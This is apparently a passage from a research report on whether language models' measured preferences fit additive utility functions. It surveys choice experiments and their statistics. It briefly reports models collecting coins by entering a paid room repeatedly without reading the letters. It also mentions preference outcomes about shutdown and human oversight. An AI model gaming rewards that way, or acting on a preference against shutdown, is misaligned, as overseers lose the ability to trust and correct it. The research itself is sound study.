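Hung studied a larger change, from one method of measurement to another. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight, using five methods, which he calls *instruments*. In one, the model made a forced choice, and in another, it predicted its own forced choice. In two more, Hung offered the model points with a rising penalty, described in numbers in one and in words in the other, and recorded when it stopped taking them. In the last, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes.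 Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, had too many missing scores, so the main analysis covers the other five.

Hung reports that 87.6 per cent of the variance that distinguishes one model from another depends on the instrument. This doesn't mean that the prompt determines 87.6 per cent of a model's answers. After putting the scores on a common scale, he divided their variation into five parts:

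| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Ranking of outcomes common to all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| Changes between instruments that affect all models alike | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that persist across instruments | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that change with the instrument | 18.6% |
| Differences between repetitions | 31.1% |

The 87.6 per cent is the fourth part divided by the sum of the third and fourth, using unrounded values. It applies only to the differences between models, which make up about a fifth of the total variation.

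A test of additivity examines one model at a time, so a different ratio is more relevant here. The parts that change with the instrument add up to 48.3 per cent of the total, and the parts that persist add up to 20.6 per cent. If we ignore the differences between repetitions, about 70 per cent of the variation in a typical model's ranking depends on the instrument, which is lower than 87.6 per cent but still a lot.

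Hung's figure stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 per cent when he left out any one model or instrument, or four outcomes that didn't suit one of the instruments. In 95 per cent of simulations without any instrument effect, the figure was below 36.5 per cent. The result still calls for caution because Hung did the work alone during a research sprint, with one wording for each instrument. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave an exchange rate of exactly zero 96 per cent of the time, so its ranking on that instrument must be mostly noise, although removing the instrument did not change the conclusion.

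The forced choices and the predictions of those choices gave nearly the same average ranking of the outcomes, with a correlation of 0.99. But the forced choices had a correlation of only 0.01 with one of the points methods and −0.29 with the other. (Hung can't completely rule out that he scored the second one backwards.) Hung did not test for additivity. So if our nine packages pass the test, we will have learned about the model's forced choices, and another method might produce a different ranking. That ranking could also be additive, with different numbers for the tasks.

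Hung's results also imply that doubling the number of repetitions would raise his measure of reliability from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the number of instruments would raise it to 0.52. The second part of our protocol therefore uses new wordings instead of more samples of the old ones, though wordings of a single question differ less than Hung's instruments do. A better check would add a second instrument, for example by asking the model to rate each package from 0 to 100 and testing whether an additive utility function fits the order of the ratings.

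### Weights, persona or prompt

In some ways, a model is easier to test than a person. A fresh copy isn't tired and doesn't remember earlier questions. Davidson concluded that making choices can change a person's later ones, but this can't happen between separate conversations with a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. People can also make their answers agree by remembering what they chose before. Separate copies of a model can't do this, so if their answers agree, the cause must be something the copies share, either the weights or the prompt. However, all the copies count as one subject, so 3,375 answers from one model are evidence about that model only.

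A model may also have learned the expected answers in training. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions resemble exercises from finance textbooks, in which a sensible investor accepts more risk only for a higher return, so the models' perfect scores on monotonicity may partly reflect learned answers. We can avoid this by writing new tasks for which no textbook gives a correct choice. The model might still recognise a questionnaire and answer differently than it would during ordinary work. Placing the choice inside a longer piece of work would make this less likely.

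The prompt can also give the model a role, or *persona*. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models in five contexts, such as writing a news article or a video script, and found that preferences shifted substantially between contexts. Hung cites its finding that the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. Leaving out the role doesn't remove the persona's influence, because the model then answers in the assistant persona its developer trained it to adopt.

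Training can put a particular trade-off into a model's weights. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk aversion of 0.0045 and measured 0.0046 on portfolio pairs not in the training data. But they used the same kind of question in training and testing, so we don't know whether the model would make the same trade-off in a different role or format.

The test by itself therefore describes a combination of weights, persona and prompt. To see whether the result holds across personas, we can repeat the test with several system prompts, such as one for a tutor, one for a software engineer and one with no role. Three roles would take 10,125 queries. Andrews would test each role separately, but we can also compare them. We first run the linear program separately for each role, so each can have its own values for the six tasks. Then we run it once on all the choices together, with the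 same six values for every role. If the joint program has a solution, a single additive function fits the choices in all the roles we tried, and the persona can't be what produced it. If only the separate programs have solutions, the model's choices are additive within each role, but the values of the tasks depend on the role.

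## Choice experiments on language models

The task-sequence experiment from the start of the report is most similar to our nine packages. In it, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between single tasks and then between sequences of two tasks. Other experiments test whether choices meet conditions that any additive utility function requires, such as transitivity, or whether utilities add over the outcomes of a gamble.

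### Two tasks in a row

Ten of the twelve tasks came from the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which describes how Anthropic tested them. Five were tasks that Claude Opus 4 had liked most, such as designing a deep-sea creature, and five were tasks it had liked least, such as planning to sabotage nuclear power plants. The other two were "Do anything you like" and an opt-out, "Do nothing". The experimenter presented each comparison in five wordings, then fitted one set of Bradley–Terry ratings to the choices between single tasks and another to the choices between sequences, with the opt-out's rating set to zero.

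The correlation between summed ratings and sequence ratings is unsurprising with these tasks, because a model would also produce a strong correlation if it only counted the harmful tasks in each sequence and never weighed one task against another.

Even a very strong correlation doesn't establish additivity. In the failing ranking of nine packages, AX is 1 and CZ is 9. If we give A, B and C the values 0, 5 and 13, and X, Y and Z the same values, the sums have a correlation of 0.98 with the ranks, although no additive function fits the ranking. An additive function does fit the order of the squared totals from the start of the report, but their correlation with the original totals is only 0.95.

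The misfit matters only if it changes the order of the options. For GPT-5 mini, a straight line predicts ratings that are too low for sequences of the most disliked tasks and too high for sequences of more neutral ones. A curved scale would produce this pattern. For example, a second harmful task may lower the rating less than the first. Curving the scale doesn't change the order of the sequences, so this misfit is compatible with an additive function.

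Haiku's opt-out is harder to explain away. Its rating was lower than the ratings of many single tasks but higher than those of sequences of the same tasks. Call two of these tasks P and Q, and write N for doing nothing. If we treat a single task as a package with nothing in the other place, the ratings put

PN over NN

NQ over NN

NN over PQ.

P and Q each appear once on each side, and N appears equally often in each place. The set is therefore balanced, so if Haiku's majority choices followed these ratings, no additive function fits them.

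Caution is warranted because the ratings are estimates from two separate sets of choices, and because the opt-out would have ended the conversation, which may not be the same as leaving one place in a sequence empty. There is also a simple explanation that would leave most of additivity intact. Suppose P is worth 2 and Q is worth 1, but doing any second task subtracts 4. Each task alone is then better than doing nothing, but the two together are worth −1. Every two-task sequence loses the same 4, so the ranking of those sequences could still be perfectly additive. To test this, we would run the linear program on the choices between sequences, with one value for each task in the first position and one for each task in the second.

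### A zero point for experiences

The opt-out gave the task ratings a zero point, which fitted utilities otherwise lack. Without a zero point, we can say that a model prefers one experience to another, but not whether either is good or bad for it.

*AI Wellbeing* (2026), a Center for AI Safety study by Ren and colleagues, does report a zero point. The study built on the method of Mazeika and colleagues and fitted Thurstone utilities, but had the models compare experiences, according to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which assesses the evidence for good and bad states in language models. On the resulting scale, *AI Wellbeing* puts coding and debugging at +0.70, formatting data at +0.50, tedious tasks at −0.33 and attempts to jailbreak the model (to talk it out of its safety rules) at −1.63.

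Comparisons between single experiences can't show which utility is zero. An experimenter can find the zero by comparing each experience with having none, or by scoring experiences in combination. Suppose every fitted score equals the true utility plus the same unknown constant k. If utilities add, two experiences with scores of 5 and 4 should together score 5 + 4 − k. If they score 6, then k is 3, and the experiences are worth +2 and +1. A third experience with a score of 2 would then be worth −1, and pairing it with the first should score 4. If the pair scores anything else, no single constant works and the utilities don't add on this scale.

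Whether a zero point is evidence for additivity depends on how the experimenter finds it. Ren and colleagues report that models try to end bad experiences when they get the chance, which ties the zero point to behaviour but doesn't by itself show that the scores add. If the scores did add, a conversation with both coding and tedious work would be worth +0.37, which is better than doing nothing but worse than formatting data. Haiku's ratings give a reason for caution, because two tasks that each ranked above doing nothing ranked below it when combined.

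### The price of a better hotel room

Many studies of choice put a price on each attribute of an option. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models book hotel rooms for a user. The rooms varied in view, floor, access to the hotel club, mini bar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which gave 480 possible rooms. The researchers paired these at random into 240 choices, using each room once.

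They then fitted a logit model, which is a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are sums over attributes. Willingness to pay is a ratio of two of its coefficients. If club access adds 2 points to a room's score and each extra Hong Kong dollar in price subtracts 0.002, club access is worth HK$1,000. The estimates for club access were HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with HK$437 in an earlier study of hotel guests.

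These figures assume additivity, so the formula gives club access the same price whatever else the room includes. This assumption may well be false, because the club serves evening cocktails and the better mini bar adds free wine and beer, so a guest with one may have less use for the other. The formula has no term for such an interaction, and would still give each a single price even if a model valued the two together at less than the sum of their separate prices. Reusens and colleagues checked whether the estimates held up under paraphrases, a different currency, a new set of choices and other changes, but none of these checks tests for interactions between attributes.

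A good fit doesn't prove that choices are additive either. On a scale where 0 means no better than a fixed preference for one position and 1 means perfect, the logit model scored 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini. We can also infer that no set of coefficients predicted all 240 choices correctly. If one had, doubling the coefficients would always have made those choices more probable, so there would have been no best estimate. This happened when Reusens and colleagues told Gemini that the user was a student on a tight budget. Gemini picked the cheapest room every time, so an additive utility function could account for every choice, but the logit model couldn't be estimated.

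Without the student, the models' choices gave ordinary estimates and an imperfect fit, so at least some choices contradicted the formula. But the formula is stricter than additivity because it assumes that the step from the 10th floor to the 18th is worth exactly as much as the step from the 18th to the 26th, and that every extra dollar is worth the same. An additive function with a free value for each of the 18 attribute levels might still fit. The linear program could test this with 240 inequalities and 11 unknowns.

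Estimates of willingness to pay also become unstable when price hardly affects the choices. When the user's company was paying, the estimate for club access from Gemini's choices rose to HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. This is probably because the estimate is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, which was close to zero.

### Looking for cycles

A cycle in a model's choices rules out every utility function, including additive ones. Choices without cycles can still fail to fit an additive function, as the ranking of nine packages shows.

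In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) looked for cycles in the choices of ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models chose between gambles such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Tversky used similar sets of gambles in 1969 because they can lead people into cycles. People may choose the larger prize when the chances of winning are close, but the better chance when they are far apart. Each model compared every pair within five sets of five gambles, in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, and gave 6,000 answers in total.

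Because answers vary, Song and colleagues tested two versions of transitivity. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires the majority choices to form a ranking. The *mixture model* supposes that the chooser draws a ranking at random for each question and answers from it. Neither implies the other. If a model picks P over Q 90 per cent of the time, Q over R 90 per cent and P over R only 60 per cent, the majority choices form a ranking, but the mixture model fails. A mixture of rankings would put P over R at least 80 per cent of the time, because P over Q and Q over R are each reversed in only 10 per cent of draws. A chooser that draws the rankings PQR, QRP and RPQ with equal probability satisfies the mixture model, but its majority choices form a cycle.

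Song and colleagues calculated 600 Bayes factors and counted a failure when the data favoured an unrestricted model by more than about 3 to 1. All 11 failures were in models that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions. Seven were in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eight of the 11 came from formats that gave the chances as percentages.

Ten of the 11 failures were failures of the mixture model. They are evidence against a chooser who switches between additive functions, since each such function produces a ranking, but they don't rule out an additive function that fits the majority choices. The other, from Llama 3 8B Instruct, was a failure of weak stochastic transitivity.

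The base models, which had no chat or instruction training, never failed, but a model could achieve this without considering the gambles. If a model always answers "Gamble 1", it will have chosen each gamble in ten of 20 trials once we pool the two orders. Rates of 50 per cent lie well inside the range that the mixture model allows, and the mixture model rules out about 95 per cent of all possible patterns of rates, so the Bayes factor in its favour would be close to 20. For weak stochastic transitivity, the same answers would give a Bayes factor of 1, which is no evidence either way. The base models' choices consistently favoured the mixture model, but they may have either had consistent preferences or ignored the gambles.

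The gambles could not have revealed any other violation of additivity. We can treat each gamble as a package of two components, a chance and a prize, but no prize appears in more than one gamble within a set, as if we offered only the packages AX, BY and CZ. An additive function can therefore fit any ranking a model gives by assigning each prize the utility of its gamble and every chance a value of zero. A test of additivity needs options that share components, so that a value inferred from one choice affects what additivity predicts for another.

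In newer models, cycles appear to depend on the subject matter. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on short stories that set moral principles against each other. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, which varied in the severity of the stories and the order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12. Models chose decisively, with rates of at least 90 per cent, in only eight of the 60 sets. For the 24 sets that fitted no single ranking, looking for an additive function behind the majority choices is pointless unless the failures come from sampling error.

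Mazeika and colleagues had found more orderly choices with a much larger set of options. They used 500 outcomes, from receiving a coffee mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and checked how many randomly sampled triples formed a cycle. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. Thurstone utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92 per cent of its held-out choices, compared with 50 per cent for simulated random answers.

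These results show that a single ranking describes the choices of large models fairly well, but they are not an exact test. Five hundred outcomes contain about 20.7 million triples, so even one cycle in 10,000 triples would mean about 2,000 cycles. Andrews notes that later stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found substantial incoherence, and he considers the strength of the finding contested. The study gives strong evidence of something close to an ordinal utility function. It gives no evidence about additivity over components, because the outcomes are whole sentences that share few parts and each has its own fitted number.

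### Gambles and expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser maximises expected utility exactly when its choices between gambles satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence here means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportions doesn't change the choice between them.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the four axioms on several families of language models. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often than models that answered at once. Tak and colleagues concluded that the models without reasoning often failed even basic requirements, and they used only reasoning models to estimate utilities.

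They then examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. It chose between a sure amount S and a chance p of winning G. To describe its choices, Tak and colleagues used the difference

w(p) × G^ρ − S^ρ,

where w(p) is the weight the model gives to the probability and ρ describes how quickly extra money loses value. They found that w(p) was close to p and ρ was close to 1. In other words, the model took the gamble almost exactly when its average payout exceeded the sure amount. This changed when the prompt told the model to act afraid, after which it almost never gambled.

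A model that always picks the gamble with the highest average payout satisfies expected utility perfectly, but it can do so just by multiplying each payout by its probability, both of which are in the prompt. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that reasoning models choose between gambles more rationally than conversational models and are less sensitive to order and framing. Its comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of this difference. If so, these tests may measure a model's arithmetic more than what it values.

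Gambles over outcomes without a stated price are more informative, because the prompt doesn't contain the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues offered models both these gambles and monetary ones. They fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' fitted utilities. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, and its correlation with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.87. The gap also shrank with capability when the prompt described an uncertain event, such as an election, and left the model to judge the probabilities.

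This is evidence that capable models come closer to expected utility, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Suppose the fitted utilities of two outcomes are 0 and 2, and a coin toss between them has a fitted utility of 0.6, where expected utility predicts 1. The spacing between these numbers comes from how often the model chose each option, and it may not be the right spacing for gambles. If we stretch the scale so that 0.6 becomes 1 while 0 and 2 stay fixed, the gap disappears and the ranking stays the same. Only a larger set of choices could show whether one stretch works for all the gambles. Even when the average gap is small, there may be a few choices that no assignment of utilities could produce.

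### The exact condition for gambles

The four axioms have the same weakness as the short list of conditions for additive utility. They are enough when we know the choice between every possible pair of gambles, but *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that they can miss contradictions in a finite set of choices. Its main example is the Allais paradox. In a common version, the first question offers a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second offers a choice between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain million in the first question and the chance of $5 million in the second.

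As with packages, we can turn each choice into a row. Each entry is the probability of a prize in the chosen gamble minus its probability in the rejected one, in percentage points:

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certain million over the three-way gamble** | −10 | 11 | −1 |
| **10% chance of $5 million over 11% chance of $1 million** | 10 | −11 | 1 |
| **Sum** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

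No utilities for the three prizes can make both rows positive, so expected utility can't explain the choices. But a program that checked these two answers against the independence axiom would find no violation. The axiom compares a pair of gambles with a mixture of the same pair. Neither pair here is a mixture of the other, so applying the axiom would require the answer to a third question, which wasn't asked.

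Fishburn solved this problem in 1975. A finite set of strict choices fits expected utility if and only if we can't multiply some of the rows by positive numbers and add them up to zero. This is the cancellation condition again, with probabilities in place of counts, and we can test it with linear programming. Lim and Strzalecki express it as a series of axioms for two choices, three choices and so on, but solving for the utilities directly is easier, as it is with packages.

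The Allais questions are useful for language models because they can test expected utility even when a model's answers are noisy. The two rows are exact opposites, so the safer and riskier gambles differ in expected utility by the same amount in both questions. If a model maximises expected utility and its errors follow the Bradley–Terry curve, it should choose the safer gamble equally often in both. Different rates would count against expected utility.

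Some sets of gambles can also make the test impossible to fail. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if prizes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the data almost surely fit expected utility, whatever the answers. Each pair of gambles then contains a prize that appears in no other pair, and we can give that prize a utility that fits the answer. They found no violations in a large data set of human choices between randomly drawn gambles. When they also required utility to increase with money, 414 of the 2,035 people whose questions could reveal a violation violated the theory. Song and colleagues' sets of gambles have the same defect because each prize belongs to only one gamble. The gambles in Mazeika and colleagues' study draw on a common set of outcomes, so their data could fail an exact test.

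### Portfolios and unknown probabilities

In the Allais questions, the experimenter states the probabilities. When a model has to judge them itself, we must find its beliefs and its utilities together. Echenique and Saito's theorem of 2015, which Andrews proposes as a test for AI systems, does this for investments. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if the sun shines:

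| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a sun ticket | Rain tickets bought | Sun tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | $2 | $1 | 10 | 4 |
| **Round 2** | $1 | $1 | 1 | 3 |

An ordinary utility function fits these purchases. In round 1, the model chose its purchase when it could also have afforded what it bought in round 2. In round 2, it had only $4 and could not afford its round 1 purchase, so the two choices don't conflict.

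Expected utility doesn't fit these choices if an extra dollar is never worth more to someone who already has more. In round 2, the prices were equal and the model bought more sun tickets, so it must have assigned sun at least as high a probability as rain. That contradicts round 1, where the model bought more rain tickets even though they cost twice as much, so it must have assigned rain at least twice the probability of sun.

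The general condition lets us detect such contradictions without knowing the beliefs. We list pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff first in each pair. Every state of the world (rain or sun) must appear equally often in first and second place, and so must every round. For each pair, we divide the price of the first payoff's ticket by the price of the second's. Echenique and Saito proved that the purchases fit expected utility, with each extra unit of money adding no more utility than the one before, if and only if the product of these ratios is at most 1 for every such list. Our list pairs 10 in rain with 4 in sun from round 1, where the price ratio is 2, and 3 in sun with 1 in rain from round 2, where the ratio is 1. The product is 2, so the purchases fail the condition.

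To see why the list must balance, write μ(s) for the probability that the model gives to state s, and m(x) for the value of one more dollar when it already has x. A model that spends its money as well as possible buys tickets until

μ(s) × m(x) = λ × price,

where λ is the value of an extra dollar of budget in that round. When we multiply the price ratios, each μ cancels because the states balance, and each λ cancels because the rounds balance. Only ratios of the form m(larger payoff)/m(smaller payoff) remain, and none of these can exceed 1.

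The unknown task values cancel in a cancellation condition just as the unknowns do in Echenique and Saito's condition. Taking logarithms turns the product in their condition into a sum, which makes the two more alike. Both require that the choices not contradict what is left after the unknowns cancel. Echenique and Saito use data on prices and amounts, while our test uses only which of two packages the model chose.

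Andrews also proposes measuring the size of a failure by ignoring comparisons between payoffs that are close together and gradually widening the margin until no contradiction remains. In our example, the contradiction disappears when we ignore comparisons between payoffs that differ by a factor of 2.5 or less, because this removes the comparison of 10 with 4. Andrews knows of no study that has applied Echenique and Saito's condition, or a related one, to a language model's choices.

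Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 against an exact condition for ordinary utility. They gave it budgets to divide between two goods in four areas, such as food and risky investments. They scored its choices on an index of how far the budgets must shrink to remove any contradictions, where 1 means not at all. The scores averaged more than 0.997 in every area, higher than people's in comparable experiments. But with two goods and few budgets, choices have few chances to contradict each other, and the choices in our two rounds of tickets would also have scored a perfect 1.

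Tak and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B preferred a gamble with a known 50 per cent chance of winning to one with unknown odds. This alone doesn't contradict expected utility, because the model may have believed that the unknown chance was below 50 per cent. It would be a contradiction if the gambles were draws from two urns of red and black balls, and the model preferred the urn with known even odds both when red wins and when black wins. The model would then have to consider red and black each less than 50 per cent likely in the other urn, although one of them must be drawn. Experimenters should therefore offer the choice twice, once with red winning and once with black.

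A graded alternative is to assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × expected utility), and to estimate α. A value of zero means random choice, and a high value means that the model nearly always takes the best option. Simulations show that such a method can estimate α well but reveal little about beliefs and utilities separately, because a stronger belief that an outcome will happen can affect choices in the same way as a higher utility. In a trial of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, one about insurance claims and one about urns with unknown contents, changing the temperature detectably changed α in two of the four combinations of model and task. Because the method assumes that choices depend on expected utility, a low α could mean that the model makes many errors or that it follows some other rule.

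### Which conditions remain untested

None of the studies in this table ran the full finite test of additivity on options with several components. Chen and colleagues used an exact condition, but for ordinary utility. The task-sequence experiment used options with several components, but compared ratings instead of testing whether any additive function fits the choices.

| Study | Models | Options | What it tested | Result | Still untested |
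|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-sequence experiment | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | One task or two in a row | Correlation of summed ratings with sequence ratings | Positive but imperfect; Haiku's opt-out changes place | Cancellation among sequences |
| Reusens and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel rooms with seven attributes | Fit of an additive formula | 0.63 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Interactions; fit of a more flexible additive function |
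| Buchanan and Foster | 12 models | Portfolios with a return and a risk | Six conditions on choice, none of them additivity | Consistent rankings, but strength of preference varied with presentation | Additivity of return and risk, which their utility function assumes |
| Song and colleagues | Ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 | Gambles with one prize | Two versions of transitivity | 11 failures in 600 tests | Everything beyond transitivity |
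| *Do large language models rank moral values?* | Five models, including GPT-5.2 | Moral principles in short stories | Transitivity | 36 of 60 sets fit one ranking | Additivity |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 models | 500 outcomes, and gambles over outcomes | Cycles, fit of utilities, gap from expected utility | Fewer cycles and smaller gaps in more capable models | Exact condition for expected utility; additivity over parts |
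| Tak and colleagues | Several model families | Mostly gambles for money | Four axioms of expected utility | Reasoning models comply more often | Exact condition for expected utility |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Budgets divided between two goods | Exact condition for ordinary utility | Average index above 0.997 | Additivity over goods |

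## Whether measured preferences predict what a model does elsewhere

Even if a model's 36 choices between packages fit an additive utility function exactly, the function may describe only how the model answers that one kind of question. If it describes something the model pursues, as many philosophical accounts of desire would require, it should also help predict how well the model works when a good package depends on the result, and what the model gives up to get one.

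Zhou and Ackerman report 94.4 per cent accuracy in predicting held-out choices in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. The held-out pairs used the same question and the same list of outcomes as the fitted pairs, so this result doesn't establish whether measured preferences predict what a model does elsewhere.

### A preferred outcome as the prize

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the fitted utilities affected the quality of a model's writing. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes came from four areas, which were saving some number of people of a given religion, saving people from a given country, saving animals of a given species, and political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted at least 88.9 per cent of held-out choices for every model in every area.

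The outcomes about saving lives have two components, a group and a number, so they could also support a test of additivity. Within a group, saving more people almost always had a higher fitted utility (the average rank correlation was 0.9998). Independence also requires the groups to have the same order whatever the number, and DeepSeek's results suggest they may not. Saving 1,000 Christians had the highest fitted utility of all its religious outcomes, but saving one Christian had the third lowest. The outcomes covered at least six religious groups, so if the order were constant, at least five outcomes would rank below saving one Christian. The discrepancy may be estimation error, and the linear program could test additivity on the choices themselves instead of the fitted utilities.

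For the main experiment, the models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome. Further comparisons changed something else in the prompt:

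| Comparison | Wins for the first version, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no sponsor | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes produced a clear improvement in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, while appeals for effort produced one in 25. The interval in the first row is consistent with a small average effect of preferred outcomes, but not with one close to that of appeals for effort. The judges also declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison.

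One objection is that the texts may already have been as good as the models could make them. Zhou and Ackerman reply that there was room for improvement, because appeals for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, while preferred outcomes won against it only 48.6 per cent of the time. It is harder to rule out an effect of training. Developers had trained all seven models to write well whatever the stakes, and this may have removed a link between preference and quality that would otherwise exist.

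Another objection is that a model may not believe its essay could save 1,000 lives. But the models wrote worse when the same kind of competition involved harmful causes. When they reasoned before writing, they also rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the scenario at face value. The drop in quality for harmful causes is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because a model trained to avoid helping with harm may react to a harmful phrase without believing that anyone will fund the cause.

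Quality did not reliably rise with the difference in fitted utility, which counts against another possible explanation, that the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough. Preferred outcomes did best in the tenth of pairs with the largest differences, where they won 57.3 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman traced this to policies, where models seemed to write worse for the ones they ranked low, rather than better for the ones they ranked high. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

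The result concerns the quality of work, and preferences may influence other behaviour more. According to Zhou and Ackerman, the earlier study by Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

### Four rooms of letters

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three Claude models many times what they would like to talk about, and picked out the most frequent topics. They then let the models move around a simulated environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters that the model could read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

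Each model explored the rooms in ten sessions without payments, ten in which entering a room cost coins and ten in which it earned coins. The payments worked against the stated preferences. Entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room of criticism cost 2, or else they paid 2 and 20. The table gives the average number of letters read per session in the favourite room, followed by the number in the room of criticism:

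| Model | No payments | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.7** | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Opus 4 was the most consistent. It read most in its favourite room under all three conditions, though only narrowly when the other room paid more. Sonnet 4 had a stronger preference when there were no payments, but payments reversed it. Sonnet 3.7 barely favoured its stated topics even without payments, and it went to the room that paid more when there were some.

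A reversal doesn't by itself count against an additive utility function. If we treat each room as a topic plus a payment, a model that likes coins enough should switch rooms. But the favourite room was 18 coins worse than the room of criticism in both conditions with payments, so Sonnet 4 should have favoured the same room in both if every coin had the same value. An additive function can still fit the averages if 18 coins matter less to the model when spending from its free starting balance of 200 than when earning. With ten sessions per condition, the favourite room's small lead when entry cost coins could also be chance.

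The number of letters read is also a poor measure of how strongly the rewards affected the models. Nobody told the models what the coins were for. Sonnet 4 did not understand that a single fee let it read every letter in a room, and it got stuck in loops when entry cost coins. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty. When entry earned coins, models sometimes went in and out of the room of criticism without reading anything, and Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes this way.

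### Recovering objectives from decisions

We can also start from decisions in realistic problems and work out which objective would explain them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with medical diagnosis. They gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability p that the patient had the condition and decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The expected costs of these decisions are

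diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed illness

defer: cost of deferring.

The method finds the penalties that best explain a model's decisions. For example, suppose the penalty for a missed illness is four times the penalty for a false alarm, and the penalty for deferring is half the penalty for a false alarm. The model should then rule out the illness when its probability is below 12.5 per cent, diagnose it when its probability is above 50 per cent, and defer in between.

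Yamin and colleagues measured consistency by counting how often a model's decision was the best one given its own probabilities and its estimated costs. They found substantial but imperfect consistency. This score measures fit more than prediction, because the costs are estimated from the same decisions. A model that made the same diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases could score at least 90 per cent without weighing anything, because some set of costs makes that diagnosis the best choice in every case.

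A harder test is to predict how a model's decisions will change when a prompt gives it new costs. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much better the decisions would be if the model kept its probabilities but adopted the new costs, then compared this with the actual improvement. They report that the estimated costs helped to predict the benefit of new costs even when a model was not fully consistent. The estimates also described the models' later decisions much better than the models' stated preferences did. But all the models had trouble describing the costs that explained their decisions and adopting the costs that a prompt specified.

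Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared standard preference questions with play in three two-player games. In one game, contributions to a common fund benefit both players but cost the contributor. In another, the players contribute to avoid a shared loss, and in the third they draw on a resource that they can exhaust. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. If X is the model's own payoff, Y is its partner's payoff and E is the effect on the environment, the utility function is, apart from a scaling factor,

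U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where m, a, q and e are weights that the method estimates. It also allows for limited planning, repeated moves and random errors.

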